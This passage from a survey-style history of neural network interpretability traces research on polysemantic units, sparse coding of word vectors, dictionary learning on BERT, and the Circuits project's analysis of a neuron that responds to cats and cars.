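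They used this score to test the claim about random directions. They took the 256 units of the fifth layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, applied a random rotation to the activation vectors, and counted how many different concepts had a detector among the 256 new coordinates. The count was 80 per cent lower than for the original units. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew as the rotation increased.

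The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it, as with the transformed word vectors in the first section. In the longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network could learn from the rotated activations. Retraining the final layers raised accuracy from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent on the original activations and to 51.7 per cent on the rotated ones. The choice of axes therefore has little effect on the network's accuracy, though it matters a good deal to a person interpreting the units.

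The longer version also explains how the earlier impression could have arisen. For the concept "head", the top pictures for one rotated direction looked highly consistent, but their theme did not extend to the rest of the pictures, and the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit.

The 80 per cent drop is strong evidence that neurons are better than random directions, at least in this kind of layer, as one would expect in a layer with a privileged basis. But it does not show that neurons are the best directions available. Neurons that line up only roughly with the network's features would still do better than a random rotation, which mixes all 256 units together.

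The method also could not show how many units are polysemantic. A unit could score above the threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring one. Their examples from GoogLeNet, a deeper image classifier, include a unit that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They described both as generalisations of a concept, which fits the first unit better than the second. The method would count each as a detector of one concept, and it would not count a unit that responded only to something missing from Broden.

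### Deleting selective units

A label also doesn't show that the network needs the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by deleting units, fixing their activations at zero and measuring the damage. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest its average over all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for ostriches and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0.

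If selective units mattered most to a network's performance, deleting them should do the most harm. In a small network trained on digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), it was −0.428, so deleting selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, deleting selective units also did no more harm than deleting other units.

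Selective units were not a sign of a good network either. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster when units were deleted than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new pictures were more robust to deletions than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, also made networks more robust. It lowered the selectivity of their units but raised the amount of information each unit carried about the class, which suggests that each unit was informative about several classes. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the input that activates a unit most, "may be misleading".

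They measured selectivity for classes, though, and said that their results might not apply to selectivity for features. A unit that responded only to curves would be monosemantic but would score close to 0, because nearly every class of object has curves. Deleting one unit at a time also underestimates the importance of anything the network stores more than once. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether neurons have single meanings. It does show that the units easiest to label are not the ones a network depends on most, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the network by labelling them.

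### Concepts spread over several filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started from the concepts. They first argued that a layer must use combinations of channels to represent at least some concepts, because it usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. For example, the Broden dataset has 1,197 concepts, while AlexNet's fifth layer has 256 channels.

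To measure the combinations, Fong and Vedaldi kept Network Dissection's thresholded maps but used labelled pictures to learn a weight for each filter in a layer, separately for each concept. The weights act as votes for or against the concept at each position. Fong and Vedaldi then compared the weighted combination with the best single filter on pictures held back from training. In AlexNet's first layer, the combination outlined 92 per cent of the concepts at least as well as the best single filter did, and in the fifth layer 76 per cent. When the task was only to tell whether a concept was present in the picture, the combination did at least as well for 85 to 90 per cent of the concepts in every layer.

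A combination of filters should do at least as well as the best single filter, since it can put all its weight on that filter. When it did worse, the cause was mostly a shortage of training images or very small objects. Combinations outlined some colours up to four times as well as the best filter did. In the fifth layer, outlining performance levelled off at about 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

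Single filters were also used for many concepts. About 15 per cent of first-layer filters were the best single filter for at least 20 of the concepts in the outlining task, while many filters in the other layers were not the best for any concept. Concepts that shared a filter were often obviously related. One filter in the fifth layer was involved with sheep, horses and cows, and its regions covered their torsos, so "torso of a farm animal" describes it fairly well. Fong and Vedaldi had measured, in a trained image network, what Hinton and colleagues called distributed representation, in which each concept uses many units and each unit is used for many concepts.

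They also criticised the habit of showing only the top pictures. In many pictures that contained the concept, the best single filter never rose above its threshold, so it missed the concept completely. They proposed showing examples taken at regular steps from the worst-scoring to the best. When they did this for dogs and aeroplanes, the single filter's regions made sense only towards the top of the range, while the weighted combination gave sensible regions for most of the examples.

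Network Dissection found that neurons match human concepts better than random directions do, and Net2Vec found that combinations of neurons chosen for a particular concept match it better still. In the fifth layer, filters that did well on their own tended to receive large weights in these combinations, a correlation that was statistically significant for 82 per cent of the concepts. Together, these compatible findings suggest that the axes are partly aligned with concepts. Such a layer could still be the rotated kind from the first section, with only as many features as neurons, or the overcrowded kind. The counting argument favours the overcrowded kind, but only if concepts count as separate features. Fong and Vedaldi found that subtracting the weights for "green" from those for "grass" and adding those for "blue" gave something closest to "sky", although the match was weak. If some concepts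 are built out of others in this way, a layer needs fewer independent directions than there are words in Broden.

### Units with several triggers

Visualisation raised the question of why one unit might respond to things with no evident connection, because activation maximisation tended to produce jumbled pictures. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, attributed the jumble to the assumption that a unit detects only one type of thing. The output unit for "grocery store", for example, must respond both to rows of vegetables and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Searching for a single image that fits both will produce a mixture of fragments. Nguyen and colleagues called such units multifaceted and compared them with the Halle Berry neuron.

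To fix this, they first separated the facets. They took the pictures for a unit, used the network's own activations to place similar pictures close together, and divided them into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 pictures nearest the centre of each cluster and started the search from that blurred average instead of from random pixels. For the bell pepper unit, this gave separate images of single red peppers, groups of peppers, and green peppers on the plant. Units in the hidden layers have no class to supply the pictures, so for these they used the 1,000 pictures out of 50,000 that most activated the unit, rather than the usual handful.

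Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets, and from the third layer on the facets became more varied. More surprisingly, units in the sixth and seventh layers often seemed to blend quite different objects. These layers are fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below and no longer has a position in the picture. One unit produced an image that looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. Its top 15 photographs included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might best be described as a "something underwater" unit. The blends disappeared in the final layer, where each unit recognises one class.

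Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. Their clusters might have been impure, in which case finer clustering would have produced separate images of turtles and divers. Or the units might be amalgams, or represent abstract concepts, because the network uses them to classify many types of picture. They also tried two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels responsible, but neither showed which explanation was right.

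Olah and Schubert (2017) took the method furthest in this period, working with GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. Google Research (2017) said when announcing the article that researchers could now visualise what every neuron in the network detects, from edges in the early layers through textures and patterns to parts of objects. Olah and Schubert were more cautious in the article itself. Some neurons responded to odd mixtures of things, which they took as a sign that neurons might not be the right units for understanding a network. They thought that random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than neurons, a position between those of Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues.

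### Four explanations and what they predict

By 2018, researchers had four explanations for why a unit might respond to several different things. These explanations make different predictions, but nobody had yet tested them against one another in a single experiment.

| Explanation | Neurons compared with random directions | Neurons with unrelated triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning belongs to the space, not to its axes | Equally meaningful | Common, since a neuron is one direction among many |
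| The neuron detects one concept with several appearances | Neurons more meaningful | Only apparent, because the triggers share a meaning |
| The visualisation creates the mixture | No prediction | Disappear with better methods or more examples |
| Training failed to separate the concepts | Neurons more meaningful in better networks | Rarer as networks improve |

The rotation experiment is evidence that the axes matter at least somewhat. The network's real features could still lie along combinations of neurons, and Fong and Vedaldi's results fit that view.

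The grocery store unit clearly represents one concept with several appearances, because it was trained on a single class. That account is much harder to test for a unit in a hidden layer. An inventive enough observer can find a description that covers almost any list of triggers, as the dispute over the Aniston neuron showed. "Something underwater" is a reasonable description of a unit that responds to whales and scuba divers, but the top pictures alone can't show whether the network treats the two as the same thing. Evidence that later layers use the unit for one purpose, whichever trigger activated it, would help.

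Some evidence supported the suspicion that the pictures were at fault. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) had introduced new constraints on the optimisation because earlier versions gave barely recognisable images, and Olah and Schubert found that many poor visualisations came from optimisation problems with standard solutions. But this cannot be the whole explanation for the underwater unit, because real photographs of turtles, divers, whales and sharks also activated it.

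Evidence was mixed on whether better networks have more readable units. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in deeper networks, and more object detectors in networks that were more accurate on a separate task, recognising human actions. Morcos and colleagues replied that larger networks have more units, so a fixed share of detectors would produce the same trend. Within a single design, better training did not reliably give more readable units. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but sharply reduced the number of concepts with a detector. Bau and colleagues guessed that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. If so, the units become less readable even though the network is no worse at separating the concepts.

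Bau and colleagues also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the width of the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units. Accuracy was about half a point lower than in the standard network, but many more concepts gained a detector of their own. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more, which they attributed to a limit on either AlexNet's ability to separate concepts or the number of concepts that help with the task. None of the four explanations predicts a gain from width alone, but having too few units does, and so would the counting argument in *Net2Vec*. Neither group asked how a layer could keep more concepts than it has channels without confusing them, or why the rarity of each concept should matter. In 2020, Olah and others named that arrangement superposition, with a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as their leading example.

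## Word vectors as sums of sparse parts, 1996 to 2021

Researchers who studied image networks began by interpreting single units and gradually came to doubt that approach. Few people expected a single coordinate of a word vector, the list of numbers that language software uses to represent a word, to mean anything. Researchers who studied word vectors looked for meaningful directions instead, and by 2016 some had found several times as many directions as dimensions. Their main tool came from vision research.

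### Sparse coding

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to short edges at a particular place and angle. To explain why, Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from an idea close to Barlow's, that the brain represents each scene with as few active elements as possible. Their algorithm learned a set of elements from photographs of natural scenes, so that a sum of a few could reproduce any patch of a photograph. The learned elements were small, edge-like patterns similar to those the neurons respond to best.

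The method, called sparse coding, writes each data point x as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on. It chooses the directions and the coefficients to make this quantity as small as possible over the whole dataset:

‖x − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ |aⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the data point and the sum that approximates it. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the size of each coefficient, and λ sets its weight. Olshausen and Field tried several forms of penalty, and the absolute value shown here later became the usual one. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary and each direction an atom.

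The penalty matters most when the dictionary is overcomplete, with more atoms than the data have dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Overlapping atoms can then reproduce the same point in infinitely many ways, as the snouts, wheels and leaves of the first section do when spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. The photograph with a snout at 0.8 and a wheel at 0.3 is represented by the point (0.65, 0.26). Strengths of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 for snout, wheel and leaves give the same point, because adding equal amounts of all three features changes nothing. The coefficients add up to 1.1 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. If λ is 0.01 and no coefficient may be negative, sparse coding returns 0.79, 0.29 and 0, whereas the simple ReLU readout gave 0 for the wheel. If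 coefficients may be negative, though, 0.5 of a snout and −0.3 of a leaf reproduce the point with a smaller penalty, so the answer depends on what one assumes about the features.

That example takes the atoms as known, but in practice the algorithm has to learn them too. It repeatedly alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for each data point, then holds the coefficients fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error. The atoms need a maximum length, since otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the coefficients smaller. With the absolute-value penalty, each step is easy to solve and has no false minima, but the combined problem can have them, so different starting points can lead to different dictionaries.

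*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) introduced the algorithm that most later work on word vectors used. It generalises K-means, a standard clustering method that represents each data point by a single cluster centre. K-SVD represents each point as a sum of several atoms, usually up to a fixed number, each with its own coefficient. It updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the data points that use it, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and fits one direction to what remains. It adjusts the coefficients in the same step, which makes the procedure converge sooner.

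In Olshausen and Field's account, the atoms correspond to neurons and the data are images. Elhage and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers apply the same mathematics with the neurons' activations as the data and the features they hope to find as the atoms.

### Word vectors have no special axes

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe use a large body of text to assign each word a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers, so that words found in similar contexts get similar vectors. These vectors have no privileged basis because the training objectives depend on them mainly through dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. The axes that training ends up with therefore depend largely on the random starting values.

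Word vectors have meaningful directions. The best-known example is that adding the vectors for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. But someone has to think of gender and choose the words before they can find that direction.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, used sparse coding to find directions without choosing them in advance. They objected that word vectors looked nothing like the classes and relationships in linguists' theories of word meaning. They converted existing vectors into longer ones with mostly zero entries, and optionally into vectors of zeros and ones. They credited the idea of an overcomplete code to Olshausen and Field. To check whether the new coordinates were meaningful, they used a word intrusion test, in which judges try to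 pick out the one word that doesn't belong in a short list of words that score high on one coordinate. By this test, the sparse vectors were more interpretable than the originals.

A person still has to name each learned atom. *Word Equations* (2020) avoids this by breaking a word's vector into the vectors of other words and a few grammatical properties. "Carbon" comes out as 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.30 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood", 0.07 of "greenhouse" and a number of smaller or grammatical terms. Most of these terms make sense, but the smallest terms in an equation are often noise. The equation for "reefs", for example, includes small negative amounts of "demon" and "witches", alongside "islands", "oysters" and "dredging".

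### The senses of an ambiguous word

The word "tie" has a single vector, although it can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, a paper that reached a journal in 2018, asked what that vector contains. They claimed that it is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had if someone had labelled every "tie" in the text with its sense before training:

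v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

They derived this from a simple model of text. In the model, every passage has a topic, represented by a vector c in the same space as the word vectors, and a word w with vector v(w) appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)). Words whose vectors point in the direction of the topic are therefore the most likely to appear. Arora and colleagues proved that, under this model, a word's vector can be rebuilt from its contexts by averaging the vectors of the words around each occurrence, averaging the results over all occurrences, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word.

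Suppose "tie" occurs 1,000 times in the text, 500 times as a garment, 400 times as a drawn match and 100 times as fastening. Its average context is then 0.5 times the average garment context, plus 0.4 times the average match context, plus 0.1 times the average fastening context. A linear transformation preserves such a sum, so the vector for "tie" is the sum of the vectors for its three senses, with the same weights. Each sense's weight is its share of the occurrences, so rare senses contribute little to the word's vector.

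The transformation, which mostly shrinks the directions of very common words, improved the results. When Arora and colleagues clustered the contexts of the word "access", the words nearest to one raw cluster centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After the transformation, they were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide". For words held out from the fitting, vectors rebuilt with the transformation had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. Without it, the average was about 0.58.

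To test the sum itself, they made artificial ambiguous words by picking pairs of words at random and replacing both members of each pair with one invented word throughout the text. They then trained vectors for the invented words and compared each with the weighted sum of the two original vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity for GloVe was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77. Two random vectors of 300 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.06, so these results are good evidence that an ambiguous word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its meanings, at least when those meanings are unrelated.

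For real words, Arora and colleagues built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a dictionary-like database. They measured how close a weighted sum of these sense vectors could come to the word's own vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the kind of vector, whereas a random vector would score around 0.1 for a word with three senses. This is weaker support than it looks, because almost any text that explains a word contains related words, and its vector will therefore point in roughly the right direction.

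### Atoms of discourse

Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so knowing that a word vector is a sum does not reveal its parts. Arora and colleagues reasoned that different words should have parts in common. The garment sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", and a small set of such directions, reused across the vocabulary, should account for all the words. This is a sparse coding problem, which they solved with K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. They called the resulting directions "atoms of discourse" because each seemed to correspond to a narrow topic. One was closest to the words "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor", and another to "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol".

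Arora and colleagues allowed each word at most five atoms. Allowing more mainly added atoms with very small coefficients, which they could not distinguish from noise. They settled on about 2,000 atoms by running the procedure several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a close match in another, and merging two runs' atoms without duplicates gave a set of about the same size. They discarded about 100 atoms that had no clear meaning.

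The table lists the five atoms that the method found for each of two ambiguous words, with each atom represented by its three closest words.

| "Tie" | "Spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
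| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The garment sense of "tie" has one atom and the drawn match has two. The atom for wires may reflect the fastening sense, and the one for opera singers is a mistake, which Arora and colleagues said was common in the last atom or two. For "spring", the metal coil and the source of water have one atom each, while the season is split among atoms for months, flowers and weather. The atoms are therefore more like the topics a word appears in than its dictionary senses. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that 2,000 atoms were too coarse to represent senses, which are far more numerous.

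They also devised a test they compared to a police lineup. Students wrote eight related words for each of the 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words. A sense of "bat", for example, was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". For each ambiguous word, the method had to pick the true senses from 20 candidates. When it chose four, 65 per cent of its choices were right and it found 75 per cent of the true senses, roughly the performance of graduate students who were not native English speakers. Random choices would have been right about 18 per cent of the time. The method scored candidates using both the atoms and the word's own vector, so the results do not measure the atoms alone. On a standard task of sorting sentences by the sense of an ambiguous word, the method was competitive with specialised systems. It beat the closest one on one of the two usual measures and lost on the other.

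The sum of senses comes from giving several meanings the same word, and it would hold even in a space with a dimension for every meaning. The atoms, by contrast, resemble superposition as Elhage and colleagues define it, because there are nearly seven times as many atoms as dimensions. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggests that this many should fit. Elhage and colleagues cite the result that recovering k active features out of n takes on the order of k log(n/k) dimensions. For five atoms out of 2,000 that is about 30, and the vectors have 300, though the result leaves out a constant factor and assumes that the directions are suitably spread and already known.

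### Thought vectors

Word vectors are fixed, with one stored per word. In the blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) extended the idea of sparse parts to vectors that a deep network computes for each input. He used networks in which an encoder compresses the input into a short vector and a decoder produces the output from it. Geoffrey Hinton had called such vectors "thought vectors".

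Others had already found directions in them by hand. Averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gave a "smile vector", and adding it to another face's vector made the decoder draw that face smiling. Goh conjectured that the whole thought vector is a sum of such directions, with only a few used at a time from a long list. He compared it to a tagging system in which each picture has a handful of tags, such as sunglasses or facial hair, and a rating for each. As long as few tags apply to any one picture, the vector can store many more tags than it has numbers.

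Goh ran K-SVD on the vectors of a network trained to reproduce photographs of faces. He found atoms for head angle, lighting, facial hair and expression, and a surprising number for the forehead and hair. Adding an atom to a face's vector changed the corresponding feature in the picture. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, because it shows that the decoder responds to the direction.

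Goh also tried NeuralTalk2, a network that writes captions for photographs. It described a picture of a keyboard with Lego figures as a group of computer equipment, leaving out the figures. The decomposition contained one atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, and Goh thought the second represented the figures. If he was right, the vector held information that the caption left out. Other atoms were harder to explain. One that seemed to count up to four also turned aeroplanes into knives, and Goh wrote that he did not understand why.

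Goh presented examples and named the atoms himself, but did not measure how many atoms made sense. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues supplied such a measure for sentences in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018). They trained a network to compress a sentence into 500 numbers and reproduce it, then used K-SVD to find 2,000 atoms in those vectors. For each coordinate or atom, they took the ten highest-scoring sentences and calculated how similar those sentences were in meaning, on a scale where numbers closer to zero are better.

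On captions of photographs, random pairs of sentences scored −3.12, the network's own coordinates −3.00, and the atoms −2.86 with at most 15 atoms per sentence. Sentences about related things usually scored between −2.8 and −2.2, so the average atom fell just short of that range. The atoms' score dropped to −3.06 with ten random sentences that used the atom instead of the top ten. On lines of film dialogue, the atoms did no better than the original coordinates. The atoms therefore improved on the coordinates on only one dataset, the improvement was small, and much of it was confined to the strongest examples. Fong and Vedaldi had found the same weakness in the usual pictures of image units.

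### Dictionary learning on BERT

In a transformer, the design behind most modern language models, a word's vector changes from layer to layer as the network takes the surrounding words into account. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to these vectors in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

Yun and colleagues used the 12-layer version of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so they expected the same directions to persist across layers and learned one dictionary for all 12. They required the coefficients to be non-negative and gave frequent words such as "the" less weight to keep them from dominating the dictionary. Training took about two days on one graphics card. They called the dictionary's atoms "transformer factors".

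To label a factor, they read a selection of the 1,000 words in context with the largest coefficients for it at a given layer. They also averaged those 1,000 coefficients at every layer to find where in the network the factor was strongest. For factors that seemed to depend on a long stretch of text, they repeatedly replaced random words with a blank marker, recorded how the coefficient changed, and fitted a simple model to estimate each word's contribution.

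Factors that peaked in early layers usually corresponded to one meaning of one word. In the input to the first layer, the strongest examples for one factor included "left" as a direction, a political position and a verb. By the fourth layer, all of them used the verb, as in leaving a place. Factors that peaked later responded to patterns. One responded to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, such as feet and then metres. None of its top 200 examples fitted this pattern at the fourth or sixth layer, but 64.5 per cent did at the eighth and 95.5 per cent at the tenth. Other factors responded to accounts of misfortune, the openings of biographies, or almost any passage that repeated itself.

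Yun and colleagues checked the "left" factor against text in which people had marked each word's part of speech. A classifier given only the factor's coefficient at the fourth layer identified whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score of 96.5, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A copy of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagging program scored 94.1. The coefficient therefore carried nearly all the information needed. But the test covered only one word, and they already knew that the factor responded to it.

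They tested another label, "consecutive adjectives", by altering a sentence that had strongly activated the factor, a quotation from a review of an album.

| Version of the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original: "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs" | 9.5 |
| Other favourable adjectives | 9.2 |
| Unfavourable adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
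| Neutral adjectives, such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most of the adjectives blanked out | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence containing a quotation mark | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues took this as confirmation, since texts closer to the pattern had higher coefficients. But the factor may instead respond to a critic's verdict, which fits the figures at least as well. A string of four neutral adjectives activated it less than a shorter string containing opinions, and most of the top examples they printed read like reviews. Some other labels look doubtful too. Of the 15 top examples they listed for a factor labelled "male name", seven contain "Jr." or "Sr.", and two concern the Latin names of a mushroom and a dinosaur.

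These tests also all concern what activates a factor. Yun and colleagues did not change a factor inside BERT to see whether the model's predictions changed, as Goh had done with faces, so the factors might describe BERT's vectors without being the parts that BERT uses. The readable factors also could not show that BERT stores more features than it has dimensions. Yun and colleagues assumed from the start that each vector was a sparse sum of entries from a dictionary with more entries than dimensions, and the algorithm will fit such a sum to any set of vectors.

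### Who proposed superposition first

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the work of Arora and colleagues was the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial neural networks, and that Goh had extended it to other kinds of vectors.

Smolensky and van Gelder were already using the word "superposition" for connectionist networks by the early 1990s, although in a broader sense. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had analysed a code that stores more items than it has units, but they designed that code themselves and did not claim that training had produced one.

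Faruqui and colleagues came closer to anticipating this work. They split trained word vectors into overcomplete sparse codes half a year before Arora and colleagues, who named them as an inspiration. But they offered the codes as better vectors, whereas Arora and colleagues claimed that the original vectors already contained the meanings, and supported this with a proof and experiments.

It is also debatable whether those vectors came from a neural network. Arora and colleagues found their atoms in vectors fitted directly to word co-occurrence counts, using a formula with no hidden layer. They reported similar results for word2vec, which is usually described as a shallow network. For deep networks, Goh has the better claim to being first. The 2022 statement therefore holds in a narrow form. Arora and colleagues were probably the first to argue that vectors learned in training are already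 sparse sums of meaningful directions, and that these directions outnumber the vectors' dimensions.

### Why researchers studying neurons made little use of this work

Elhage and colleagues describe the work on embeddings and on neurons as parallel lines of research. They say the superposition hypothesis for neurons grew out of a separate conjecture that the combined activity of other neurons determines which meaning a polysemantic neuron has on a given input. By then, researchers had been applying sparse coding to trained word vectors for about five years.

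One likely reason is that the two groups found different things surprising. People expect the coordinates of a word vector to be unreadable. In an image network, many units are readable, and a random rotation makes them less readable. A unit that responded to both cats and cars therefore looked like an anomaly that needed its own explanation, which decomposing word vectors did not seem to offer.

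The aims differed too. Faruqui and colleagues wanted vectors that looked more like theories of word meaning, and Arora and colleagues compared their method with other systems for telling word senses apart. Researchers who wanted to understand how a network computes needed to follow features through the weights from one layer to the next, and a table of word vectors has no layers. BERT does have layers, but Yun and colleagues used their dictionary to examine its vectors, not to trace how one factor produces another.

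Lack of contact between the two groups is a poor explanation, because Goh belonged to both. His post thanked the journal Distill for its design, and he was one of Olah's co-authors on the 2020 article that gave superposition its current name among interpretability researchers. At OpenAI, he later co-authored *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), whose autoencoders limit the number of active features in the same way as one of the networks that Trifonov and colleagues trained in 2018. The older algorithm also remained viable. Stanford AI Lab has since reported that a version of K-SVD is competitive with sparse autoencoders on all six measures of a standard benchmark.

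The evidence may not have been strong enough to persuade anyone who doubted that word vectors were sums of sparse parts. Goh ended his post by asking whether sparse sums were the true form of the vectors or only an approximation, and whether sparsity was an implicit assumption of the network's design. Finding more readable atoms could not answer these questions while the true features remained unknown. Elhage and colleagues later trained small networks on features they had made up, so that they could compare what a network stored with what it had received.

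## The Circuits project names the problem and proposes a cause, 2020

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying neural networks the way early biologists studied tissue under a microscope, one small part at a time. The essay opened Circuits, a project published in Distill that examined one image classifier in great detail. The classifier was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Olah and Schubert had visualised in 2017. After thousands of hours studying its neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that most were understandable, and that the weights between them often were too.

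They made three claims, which they called deliberately speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, often the directions of single neurons. The second is that features and the weights connecting them from layer to layer form circuits that people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

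The first claim, which draws on both sides of the earlier dispute over random directions, is that neurons are usually the place to look, but another direction may be the better unit of analysis, especially where a neuron is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues set a fairly high standard of evidence for saying that a neuron has one meaning. They gave seven arguments that a family of neurons detects curves, which included drawing artificial curves at many angles, rotating photographs until one detector stopped responding and the next started, and setting the weights by hand to rebuild the detector. They still conceded that the neurons might, in rare cases, also respond to something else.

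### A neuron for cats and cars

Their example of a neuron that fails the standard is 4e:55, unit 55 in the layer called mixed4e. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and Schubert had already shown this unit in 2017 and described its triggers as cats, foxes and cars.

The evidence comes from a refinement of activation maximisation. Searching for one image that excites a unit usually finds only one of its triggers, so Olah and Schubert searched for several images at once and penalised similarity between them. They measured similarity by making a table for each image, with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two channels' activations, summed over all positions, so it is large when both respond strongly in the same places. The penalty grows with the cosine similarity between the tables of different images. For unit 4e:55,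 this produced separate images of cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues inferred that the neuron is not responding to something cats and cars share. The search adds a detail to an image only if the detail raises the activation or satisfies one of the added constraints. If the neuron responded to, say, smooth symmetrical shapes, the images should have shown them. Instead they contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny front of a car. Photographs that activate the neuron show the same things.

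This is good evidence that the neuron has several triggers, but weaker evidence that the triggers are unrelated. Olah and Schubert had warned that the pressure to make images differ can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes. They also wrote in their notes on each layer that when neurons in mixed4e react to several concepts, the concepts usually still look alike, such as the satellite dishes and sombreros that triggered one neuron. A car seen from the front has two round lights above a grille, which looks somewhat like a face. Cat legs are much harder to explain this way. A similar doubt arises in language models, where a neuron may respond to two senses of "bank" only because they share a spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that the same word used with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning.

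The essay's glossary calls a feature pure if it responds to a single latent variable, meaning one underlying property of the scene, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. "Multifaceted", a term from Nguyen and colleagues, covers any feature that responds to several different cases, whether or not they are related. Both 4e:55 and a neuron that detects dog heads from any angle are multifaceted, but only 4e:55 is polysemantic.

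Olah and colleagues traced how the dog neuron came to respond to several cases. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. A later neuron then adds the two together and responds to both. This explains the neuron better than a list of the photographs that activate it most. But a person still has to judge whether the cases belong together, as two views of a dog do, because a network could add a cat pathway to a car pathway in the same way.

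### The car circuit

The proposed cause of polysemanticity is based on a circuit that spans a few middle layers of InceptionV1. These layers are convolutional, so the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A person can see from the grid where in its window the later unit responds to the earlier one.

The circuit starts with detectors for parts of cars. A unit in mixed4c combines them, responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues regarded it as a pure car detector. It feeds a number of units in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect something else, in particular dogs, although mixed4d could have kept the car signal separate by copying it to a dedicated unit.

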